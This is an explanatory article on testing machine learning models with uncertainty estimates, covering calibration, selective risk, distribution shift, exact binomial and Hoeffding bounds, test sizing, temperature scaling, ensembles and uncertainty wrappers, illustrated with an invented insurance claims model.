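# Testing machine learning systems with uncertainty estimates: calibration, shift tests and release decisions

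## What predictive uncertainty is and what a release decision asks

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Every such model makes some errors. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to estimate how likely each output is to be wrong. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes the field's aim as systems that "know what they don't know". Someone who must decide whether to approve a model for use wants these estimates, but also needs to estimate, from tests, how often the model fails.

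In this invented example, an insurer wants a model to read incoming claims and decide whether to pay them. The model is wrong on 8% of all claims. Staff can decide claims by hand, so the model doesn't have to decide every claim, but at most 2% of the claims it decides without a human may be wrong. May the insurer release the model?

### Why one test settles nothing

When a test fails in ordinary software, a programmer can look for the line of code that caused the failure. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on parameters that an optimisation procedure adjusted until the network got most of the training examples right, and nobody knows what the individual parameters mean. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, concludes that conventional bug fixing is impossible for neural networks. A developer can add the failed case to the training data and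 retrain, but the new parameters may then fail on cases that used to work.

So a failed test may be one of the expected errors. Wiesbrock notes that users may well be satisfied with a model that misclassifies one input in 10,000, and that the tester may have hit that one input. A single pass is equally weak evidence. The claims model passes a randomly drawn test with probability 92%, but a model that errs on 40% of claims still passes with probability 60%. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) concludes that a bug in a learned model shows in its aggregate behaviour over many examples, and usually not in one response.

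Wiesbrock therefore treats each test as a Bernoulli trial, which has two possible outcomes. The test fails with a fixed but unknown probability p, called the failure rate. A requirement on the model sets a maximum for p. For the insurer, p is the probability of an error among the claims that the model decides alone, and the maximum is 0.02.

But p has no definite value until someone specifies where the test cases come from. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of about 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure about 86%. Both count correctly, but neither result matches the accuracy in Germany, which would be 90.7% because there are roughly three dogs for every four cats. The testers need to know the operating domain, which is the range of inputs and conditions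 in which people mean to use the system, together with their frequencies. Engineers of automated vehicles have long written down the conditions (weather, roads, time of day) under the name "operational design domain". Wiesbrock adds the frequencies, without which a statistical requirement has no definite meaning.

### The model's doubt and the tester's doubt

Predictive uncertainty is about how likely the answer for one input, here a claim, is to be wrong. The model, or a procedure that runs on top of it, produces this number, which varies from claim to claim. The tester's uncertainty is about p, and it depends on how many cases the tester has labelled and how well they represent the operating domain.

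A model's predictive uncertainty can be large when the tester's uncertainty about its failure rate is small, and vice versa. Suppose a model guesses the tosses of a fair coin. Its confidence is 50% on every toss, so its predictive uncertainty is as high as it can be with two outcomes. But after a million tosses, the tester knows that the failure rate is 50%, give or take a tenth of a percentage point. Now suppose a claims model gives 99.9% confidence to every answer, and the tester has labelled only ten claims, all of which the model got right. The predictive uncertainty is tiny, but the tester knows very little about the failure rate, because a model that errs on one claim in five would still get all ten right about 11% of the time.

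*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, reports 728 answers on Portuguese test items with a confidence that rounded to 1.00. Of these, 724 were correct. The 95% interval for the true error rate among such answers ran from 0.15% to 1.40%. Testers usually report this kind of uncertainty as a confidence bound, a limit that lies above the true failure rate with a stated probability, such as 95%.

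The insurer's 2% limit applies to p. High scores alone don't show that the system meets it, because we can only tell how reliable the scores are by comparing the system's predictions with correct answers.

### Confidence scores, calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to an output to express how likely that output is to be correct. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), allow confidence scores on any scale, as long as a higher value means the answer is more likely to be right, and reserve the word "probability" for numbers between 0 and 1. Scores between 0 and 1 are convenient for testers, who can check them directly against counts of correct outputs. DIN, the German standards institute, has a specification for the field, DIN SPEC 92005 (DIN, 2024).

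Predictive uncertainty includes more than the score for one answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates confidence in a specific answer from the spread of the model's probabilities over all possible answers. For example, a model that names the cause of water damage might put 50% on a burst pipe and 50% on rain, or 50% on a burst pipe and 5% on each of ten other causes. Its confidence in "burst pipe" is the same in both cases, but entropy, a common measure of spread (H = −Σ p log₂ p), is 1 bit in the first case and about 2.7 bits in the second. Confidence helps in accepting or ranking particular answers, while the spread is more relevant to whether to rely on the model for this input at all.

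Calibration and discrimination are two separate ways in which scores can be good. Scores are calibrated if they match the observed rate of success, so that 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are correct. In symbols, P(correct | score = c) = c for every value c that occurs. Scores discriminate if correct answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the numerical values. A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score. Ties count as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains, so uninformative scores have an AUROC of 0.5.

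The two properties can diverge widely. In an invented example, models A and B give the same ten answers, eight right and two wrong, and differ only in their scores.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each of the 8 correct answers | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Score on each of the 2 wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Average score | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pairs in the right order (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

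Model A is perfectly calibrated on these cases but useless for ranking, because its scores don't show which two answers to check. Model B ranks perfectly but is overconfident, meaning that its stated confidence exceeds its observed rate of success. A confidence of 0.95 implies one error in twenty such answers, but both answers given that score are wrong. Ten cases are enough for an illustration but not for a measurement. Model A's method works for any number of cases because, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes, a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero.

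Model B's defect is easier to fix than model A's. Model B's scores only need to be remapped so that 0.95 counts as low, but no remapping would fix model A's. More generally, Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that recalibration cannot correct ranking errors if it preserves the order of the scores.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals: the confidence a language model states in words, the agreement among its repeated answers, and a signal from inside the network. The researchers preregistered a prediction that the signals would differ in calibration, but the calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, with no detectable difference. Yet agreement among answers had more than double the resolution of stated confidence, where resolution is the extent to which the chance of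 being correct varies with the score. The calibration figures pool different questions for each signal, which weakens the comparison, but a tester who looked only at those figures would have had no reason to prefer one signal to another.

### Abstention and selective risk

A system abstains when it withholds an answer, and the designer chooses what happens next. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, by Ruggieri and Pugnana, surveys models that reject the case, pass it to another model, defer to a human expert or just inform the user that the prediction is uncertain. The insurer has people to decide difficult claims, so its model can abstain whenever the score falls below a threshold t.

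Two quantities describe the result. Coverage, in this setting, is the share of cases that the system answers, P(score ≥ t). Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

selective risk = P(wrong and score ≥ t) / P(score ≥ t).

The insurer's model makes about 80 errors on 1,000 claims. If a threshold lets 700 claims through, the 2% limit allows 14 errors among them. The scores must then place the other 66 errors among the 300 claims that go to humans, an error rate of 22%. Scores like model A's do not separate hard claims from easy ones, so the 700 claims would contain 56 errors on average, and the selective risk would stay at 8% however few claims the model answered.

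The insurer's plan therefore depends on discrimination. If the scores are also calibrated, the insurer can use them to predict the error rate among the answered claims before anyone has labelled those claims, but only for as long as the calibration holds.

### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A model can be uncertain about a claim for two reasons. One is noise in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty. A scan may be so poor that a digit could be a 1 or a 7, or two experienced assessors may disagree about the same file. Valdenegro-Toro counts both sensor noise and disagreement among annotators as aleatoric. The other reason is lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. If the training data held only three claims for damaged boats, the model had little data on boats to learn from.

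Textbooks give a rule that needs qualification in both parts: more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. For example, a model cannot predict the tosses of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy, however many past tosses it is trained on.

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring more features of each case reduces it on average, provided the features are informative. For example, a second photograph of the damage may resolve uncertainty that would remain even after adding a thousand claims with one photograph each.

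Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction. Inputs are of type 0 or type 1, and all training data is of type 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. Every type 1 input has the same label, a fixed hidden bit. A model that must label a type 1 input faces one full bit of uncertainty, none of it noise, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would be certain of the label. A single type 1 example would reveal the bit, but no number of type 0 examples would. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source removes.

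The construction is extreme, but Young also shows that a similar problem arises in ordinary cases. If type 1 makes up a small share of the training data, more data does eventually reduce the uncertainty, but a new batch has almost no effect unless it is large enough to contain a few examples of that type. If one claim in 10,000 concerns a boat, the next 1,000 claims will probably contain none, so the insurer would do better to look for boat claims specifically.

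A tester should also be wary of software that reports the two components as separate numbers. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), researchers have recently questioned whether the two can be cleanly separated in large models, where incomplete knowledge and random variation interact.

The tester's own uncertainty about p comes from a lack of knowledge. Labelling more claims from the operating domain reduces it, even when the claims themselves are noisy, as with the million coin tosses, but labelling claims from elsewhere may not help.

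### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data the system receives in use. We write x for an input and y for its correct label.

- **Shift in the inputs** (covariate shift). The frequencies of the inputs x change, while the correct label for each input stays the same. The insurer starts to accept phone photographs where it used to demand scans.
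- **Shift in the class frequencies** (label shift). The frequencies of the labels y change, while the inputs within each class look as they did before. A campaign by claims agents brings in many more claims that the insurer ought to refuse, of the same sorts as it has always refused.
- **Shift in the relation of input to label** (concept shift). The correct label for the same input changes. The insurer rewrites its policy, and a claim for a stolen bicycle that it would have paid in March is one it should refuse in April.

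These shifts distort test results in different ways. Wiesbrock's two testers disagreed only because their class frequencies differed, and weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real proportions corrects this. Phone photographs call for new test cases, because nobody has measured how the model does on them. Concept shift can be the hardest to notice. If only the policy changes, the claims and confidence scores look the same as before, and the old test set still counts answers that are now wrong as correct, so only fresh labels will reveal the shift.

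### The order of the work

The tester starts with the requirement, which specifies the operating domain, the limit on selective risk, and the number of test cases needed to show that the model meets that limit. The next steps are to get a confidence score for each output and to choose which cases to run and label. Once the cases are labelled, the tester measures calibration and discrimination, then searches for inputs on which the model is confident but wrong and for changes in the data that make its scores misleading. It then makes sense to fix the abstention threshold using a calibration set, which is labelled data kept apart from both training and the final test. The release decision follows. Monitoring and retesting come after it, because the insurer's claims and policies will keep changing.

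## Stating the release requirement and how many test cases it needs

A limit of 2% on the error rate is not yet a requirement that a tester can check. The tester also needs to know which claims count, what an error is, and how sure the insurer wants to be. The insurer might write:

> The requirement covers the claims that the insurer receives in an ordinary year, in their usual proportions. The model decides at least 60% of them without a human. At most 2% of its decisions are wrong, where a wrong decision is one that two senior assessors would both reverse. A test on newly drawn claims must establish the 2% limit with 95% confidence.

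The first sentence of the requirement sets the operating domain, including how often each kind of claim occurs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's terrain warning that sounds too late at a certain combination of altitude, descent rate and distance from the ground. Finding that combination proves that the warning can fail, but a certification authority also needs to know how often aircraft meet those conditions, which a single failed test can't show.

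The definition of an error can decide whether a system passes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had learned simulated control tasks by trial and error, with a failure limit of 5%. One agent, driving a simulated car, didn't finish its task in 1.6% of 10,000 runs and broke the safety rules in 3.0%. It would have passed on either count alone. But 4.6% of the runs had at least one of these faults, and the upper confidence bound on that rate was 5.1%, so the agent failed. The insurer also has to decide which errors to count together. If refusing a valid claim is much worse than paying an invalid one, a single limit on both may hide too many wrongful refusals.

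The model must decide at least 60% of claims because it could otherwise meet the 2% error limit by passing every claim to a human. Only decided claims count towards the error rate, so the tester keeps drawing claims until the model has decided 600 of them. This takes about 857 claims if the model decides 70%. The abstention threshold has to stay fixed throughout the test.

The 95% describes the test procedure, which must give a model whose true error rate is above 2% at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that a model that passed meets the limit, because that probability also depends on which models the insurer tests. If they all err on 3% of claims, every model that passes exceeds the limit.

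### From a system target to a limit on the model

The insurer can choose 2% directly, because each wrong decision is itself the harm. In a larger system, a model's errors cause harm only through what the other components do with them, so engineers have to work backwards from the harm to the model's requirement. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera films the ground ahead of a taxiing aircraft, a neural network looks for "no entry" signs in each image, and the system warns the crew when it confirms a sign.

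An earlier safety assessment of this system allowed 4 failures in 10,000 flights from signs that the network misses. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai works with half of that, 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. The network gets 12 images in the time available for a warning, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability q, independently of the others, then

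P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12.

The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 at q ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at q ≤ 0.1, where the sum is about 0.5 in 10,000. The network can therefore miss up to one image in ten and the system will still meet its limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

This generous allowance assumes that images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive images from one camera are not. Glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in all 12 images or in none, so a 10% miss rate per image makes the system miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Pai argues that the assumption only serves to set the requirements, and that engineers must then verify the component on realistic, correlated images. This defence works only if engineers also count missed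 signs, because a network can meet the limit for single images and still be far from the target. Pai does list the limit for whole signs among the requirements to verify.

### When the test finds no errors

Suppose the tester runs n independent cases and the model gets all of them right. A model with failure rate p does this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, since any higher failure rate would make such a clean result even less likely:

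(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after 300 cases without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Read the other way, the formula gives the smallest test that can establish a limit:

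| Highest tolerable failure rate | Cases needed at 95% confidence, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 2% (the insurer) | 149 |
| 1 in 5,000 (Pai's signs) | 14,978 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion |

Showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes ten times as many test cases. At one case per second, three billion cases would take 95 years, and someone would have to supply the correct answer for each.

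### When the test finds some errors

A test that tolerates no errors is cheap but harsh, since even a model well within the limit will sometimes err. The exact binomial bound, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to any number of errors. If the model makes k errors in n cases, the 95% bound is the failure rate u at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly 5%:

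Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

With k = 0 this is the formula for a clean test. Suppose the insurer's model makes 6 errors in 600 decisions. A model with a true error rate of 2% would make 12 on average, and would make 6 or fewer 4.4% of the time. The exact bound is 1.96%, so the model passes. With 7 errors the bound is 2.18% and the model fails, although its observed error rate is only 1.17%. A model with a true error rate of exactly 2% would make 7 or fewer errors 8.7% of the time, which is above the insurer's 5% limit.

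Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

u = k/n + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n)).

For 6 errors in 600 this is 1% + 5.0%, or about 6.0%, three times the exact bound. The second term doesn't depend on the number of errors, so it has to be wide enough for an error rate near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. That makes it far too wide for an error rate near 1%. Even with no errors, the insurer would need 3,745 cases to establish the 2% limit this way, compared with 149 using the exact bound. Pai uses a two-sided version of the inequality to size a test of the sign detector, with a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points and a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. This gives 26,393 independent images, which Pai calls a pessimistic worst case.

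Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent cases and a known range of values, so it can be used for quantities that are not simple counts of right and wrong, such as the money lost per claim. But a wide range makes the bound nearly useless. GS and colleagues used it for an agent's average reward, and in one setting the average over 10,000 runs was 26 while the lower bound was −274. That margin of 300 implies that they allowed for rewards spanning a range of 20,000. For plain error counts, there is no reason to prefer Hoeffding's inequality to the exact bound.

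Many evaluations of language models use neither and rely on the normal approximation, which takes the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this fails on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals with a nominal 95% level contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if the tester had proved the model perfect. The approximation would also mislead the insurer at 600 cases, where 7 errors give a one-sided bound of 1.89% and the model would pass a test it should fail.

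Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a corrected approximation, or a Bayesian interval, because the exact method usually gives wider intervals than necessary. GS and colleagues choose the exact method because its error probability never exceeds the stated level, which is also why its intervals are wider. The difference is small here and changes neither decision, since Wilson's one-sided bound is 1.92% for 6 errors and 2.14% for 7. The exact bound is the natural choice for a release requirement that allows at most a 5% chance of passing a bad model.

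### The chance that a good model passes

These bounds protect the insurer from releasing a bad model, but they don't ensure that a good model passes. The probability that a good model passes is the power of the test. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, point out that a tester can compute this power exactly in advance. The tester finds the largest number of errors a model can make and still pass, then sums the binomial probabilities up to that number, using the error rate the developers expect. Across 432 simulated settings, the formula differed from the observed pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average.

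For the insurer's 2% limit at 95% confidence, three possible tests compare as follows:

| True error rate | 149 cases, no errors | 600 cases, at most 6 errors | 1,500 cases, at most 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 22% | 61% | 92% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 20% | 35% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 3.4% |

A model exactly at the limit is about equally likely to fail any of the three tests, but a better model is much less likely to fail a larger one. A model that errs on 1% of its decisions, half of what the insurer permits, fails the 149-case test more than 75% of the time, the 600-case test 39% of the time and the 1,500-case test 8% of the time. The 149-case test is the smallest that can show that a model meets the limit, but it is a sensible choice only if the developers expect almost no errors. An insurer that expects a 1% error rate should plan to test about 1,500 decisions.

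The number of test cases needed depends most on the margin between the true error rate and the limit. Priye and colleagues give figures for a limit of 10%, with a 5% chance of approving anything wrongly and an 80% chance that a good system passes. If the true error rate is 5%, the tester needs 179 cases. A separate guarantee for each of fifty groups requires 450 cases per group at the same error rate, because the tester has to divide the 5% chance of wrong approval among fifty decisions. If the true error rate in those groups is 9%, each group needs 13,407 cases.

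The insurer would also need more test cases if it wanted the 2% limit to hold for each of ten types of claim. Dividing the 5% by ten leaves 0.5% for each type, and the smallest clean test grows from 149 cases overall to 263 for each type, or 2,630 in total.

The exact bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of cases in advance, so it does not apply if the tester adds a few hundred more after a model narrowly fails. GS and colleagues recommend adding runs for as long as early results look promising, but a tester who checks the results repeatedly needs other methods.

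### What the error rate refers to

So far the 600 decisions have been a random sample of the insurer's claims. A published benchmark instead has a fixed set of questions, and people often report the share of correct answers without specifying what it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions that the benchmark samples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

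The distinction affects the error bars because language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a tester asks n questions, K times each. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a common way to split the score on a question into the model's average on that question and random noise around it. Let B be the variance of these averages between questions, and W the variance of the noise. The average score over all answers then has variance

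- W/(nK) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy, and
- B/n + W/(nK) as an estimate of generalized accuracy.

More runs per question shrink W/(nK) but don't change B/n. With enough runs, a tester can know a model's accuracy on 60 claims almost perfectly and still know little about its accuracy on the insurer's claims in general. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The insurer needs to know generalized accuracy because it will never see the test claims again. An estimate of generalized accuracy still applies only to claims like those in the sample, so the sample has to represent the operating domain.

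For the same reason, repeated runs of one question are not independent cases. If the model misreads a blurred invoice once, it will probably misread it again. Survey statisticians measure how much information this repetition loses with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the insurer runs 60 claims ten times each, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 8.2, so the 600 answers carry about as much information as 73 independent ones. If the ten runs of each claim always agree, the 600 answers carry only as much information as 60. A tester who counted 600 correct answers as independent cases would then report a bound of 0.5% on the error rate, but the bound for 60 cases without an error is 4.9%.

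The mistake can be much larger than this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in language models, estimates that treating each generated answer as independent would have inflated one effective sample size more than a hundredfold. The usual remedy is to treat all the answers to one question as a cluster. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this by resampling whole questions instead of single answers. But clustering needs enough questions to work. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered error bars based on the normal approximation were also unreliable on small tests, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of roughly 50 clusters.

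For a simple pass-or-fail test, the insurer can avoid the problem by running each claim once. It should also watch for claims that are related in other ways, such as a hundred claims from the same hailstorm.

Keller and colleagues also use a generalized linear mixed model to get more information from the same data. In this regression, the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a common distribution. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as plain averages, but with narrower intervals. However, the regression requires more assumptions about the data, only some of which the tester can check. An insurer whose approval depends on the narrower interval would be relying on those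 assumptions as well as on its test cases.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs, which helps a tester decide what to collect next. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. On one, word problems about small tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, which asks whether arguments are logically valid, performance varied less between questions and more between runs. A tester would learn more by adding new questions for the first task and by repeating runs for the second.

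### Certifying black boxes and the problem of very rare failures

None of these bounds requires access to the model's internals, which makes them attractive to regulators and buyers. GS and colleagues designed their procedure for organisations that buy an agent from a vendor and can only send it inputs and observe its actions. The organisation approves the agent under given conditions if the exact bound on its failure rate is at most 5%, then repeats the test with noise in the agent's sensors and controls to find where the approval still holds.

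Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar test for regulation. They note that the European Union's AI Act and comparable frameworks demand evidence of safety without specifying a tolerable failure rate. A public authority would first set that rate and the range of input variations the system must withstand. The developer would then have to show that the system's failure rate is below the limit. A tool called RoMA takes a sample of inputs, generates many slightly altered copies of each, and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a standard transformation, RoMA uses it to estimate how often an alteration would cause an error. A second tool averages the estimates over the inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

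Separating the choice of a limit from the measurement is sensible, since no test can determine how many errors a society should accept. The measurement is weaker. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative" and may lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough, as would happen with the insurer's model, which has a 1% observed error rate and a 6% bound. They also concede that the scores sometimes don't follow a normal distribution, which voids the formal guarantee. Finally, they concede that random sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic errors, so that an unsafe system gets a certificate.

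Their main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a standard from aviation. The test counts failures per image, so engineers would first need a conversion like Pai's. Even if the limit were one failure in a billion images, Hoeffding's inequality would require at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples at the 99% confidence that Levy and Perl suggest. At a million samples per second, that would take about 73,000 years. Using the normal distribution doesn't make the approach precise enough either. In a comparison that Levy and Perl cite in its favour, RoMA estimated a language model's robustness at 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is tolerable for a limit of 2%, but is 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion.

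Evidence for such limits has to come from something other than counting failures in random samples. Ray and Thakkar combine sampling with proof. In one of their examples, a solver proves that a program is correct on all inputs below 50, which make up 99.4% of the inputs in use. Only the remaining inputs need sampling, and each test on them is 176 times as informative as a test on a random input. On programs with rare failures concentrated in a few regions, their tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. However, the solver works on ordinary code, and Levy and Perl note that exact proofs about neural networks become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

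The insurer can still use part of the idea if it knows which claims can produce the worst errors. Suppose it will tolerate a wrong payment of more than €50,000 on at most one claim in 100,000, and only one claim in 1,000 is for that much. Random sampling would need about 300,000 clean cases. But that limit equals a 1% error rate among the large claims, so 299 clean cases drawn from those alone are enough. This result depends on the insurer's figure for how common large claims are. If they become twice as common, the same test supports only a looser limit of one in 50,000.

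## Getting an uncertainty estimate from the model

The insurer needs a confidence score for every claim so that it can pass doubtful ones to its staff. Which method it can use depends on its access to the model. A team that trained the network can retrain it or read its internal values, while a vendor's customer may only be able to send claims and read the answers.

### Softmax probabilities and temperature scaling

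The last layer of a classifier computes a number z for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The constant T, the temperature, is normally 1, and the highest probability serves as the confidence score. This score requires no extra computation, but it is often too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that image and document classifiers typically had a calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 4 to 10 percentage points. They suggest that networks become overconfident because a network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

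Temperature scaling sets T to a value other than 1. Suppose the claims model chooses between paying, refusing and asking for more documents:

| | Pay | Refuse | Ask for documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Probability at T = 2 | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 |

Dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the decision is still to pay and the model's accuracy doesn't change. To find T, the tester minimises the average of −ln p over a calibration set, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. This takes a fraction of a second. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, it reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while a more flexible method with thousands of parameters to fit increased the error to 25.5%. The tester can also use this method when a vendor returns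 only probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same result as dividing the logits by T.

One temperature applies to all inputs, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident on handwritten claims and underconfident on typed ones. Small calibration sets are also a danger. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the set contains no errors, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit pushes every confidence towards 1. With the insurer's 8% error rate, a set of 30 claims has about an 8% chance of containing no errors. A simple precaution is to forbid values of T below 1.

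Temperature scaling can also change which claims go to staff. With two classes it never changes the order of the claims by confidence, but with three it can. For example, at T = 1 a claim with probabilities 0.60, 0.40 and 0 has lower confidence than one with 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At T = 2 the first claim has the higher confidence, 0.55 against 0.47. The insurer should therefore fix T before it chooses its abstention threshold.

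### Dropout and ensembles

A single network's probabilities can't show whether another equally good network would have given different ones. Two methods use several predictions to estimate how much the probabilities would vary between such networks.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, developers leave it on and run the same input through the network, say, 30 times. They average the predicted probabilities and treat the spread as a sign of uncertainty. A network that already uses dropout needs no new training, but each decision takes 30 runs. The runs also share one set of trained weights, so they can all make the same mistake.

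An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately, usually from different random starting values. They run every network on the same input and treat more disagreement as more uncertainty, as the German company IABG describes in a blog post. Suppose five networks each give a 60% probability that the insurer should pay a claim. On another claim, three networks give 99% and two give 2%. The average is about 60% in both cases, but the agreement on the first claim suggests that it is hard to decide on the evidence, while the disagreement on the second suggests that the training data didn't determine how to treat such claims.

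The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero for the first claim and 0.97 − 0.11 = 0.86 bits for the second. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) accordingly classes dropout and ensembles as methods that mainly approximate epistemic uncertainty, whereas softmax scores mostly capture noise in the data.

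Training and running five networks takes five times as much compute as one. The networks usually learn from the same data, so they may also agree on a wrong answer. If all the training claims for boats carried the same labelling mistake, all five networks would probably reproduce it with confidence. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, object that ensembles also lack statistical guarantees, so nothing ensures that a stated 2% uncertainty is an upper limit on the error rate.

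### The uncertainty wrapper

Gerber and colleagues work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, which developed the uncertainty wrapper to supply such a limit. The wrapper treats the model as a black box and estimates uncertainty from the conditions under which the input arose. Building one takes four steps:

1. Experts list quality factors, which are measurable conditions that could cause errors. For a camera these include rain, a dirty lens and the distance to the object. The insurer might choose scan resolution, handwriting and the number of pages.
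2. An algorithm grows a decision tree from cases where the developers know whether the model was right. Each node splits the cases on one factor, such as a resolution below 150 dots per inch, so as to separate cases with high and low error rates. The final groups are the leaves of the tree.
3. The developers run new labelled cases from the operating domain through the tree and count the model's errors in each leaf. From these counts they calculate an upper confidence bound on each leaf's error rate. The wrapper reports this bound for every later input that reaches the leaf.
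4. A separate check estimates whether the input lies within the model's intended scope. A car could compare its GPS position with the borders of Germany if the developers built its sign recogniser for German roads.

If the scope check gives a probability s that a claim is out of scope, and the leaf's bound is u, the chance of an error is at most s + (1 − s)u. With s = 4% and u = 1.5%, this is 5.4%.

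Running the tree takes almost no compute, but calibrating it takes many labelled cases. With the exact binomial bound at 99.9% confidence, a leaf with 200 cases and no errors gets a bound of 3.4%. To bring a leaf's bound below 2%, the insurer would need 342 claims in that leaf with no errors.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on German traffic signs. The study randomly divided 1,307 series of images, each taken as a car approached a sign, between training, calibration and testing. It added nine simulated defects to the images, including rain, darkness and dirt on the lens, in combinations based on weather records and real street locations. The tree had at most eight levels and at least 200 calibration cases per leaf, and the bounds had a confidence level of 99.9%.

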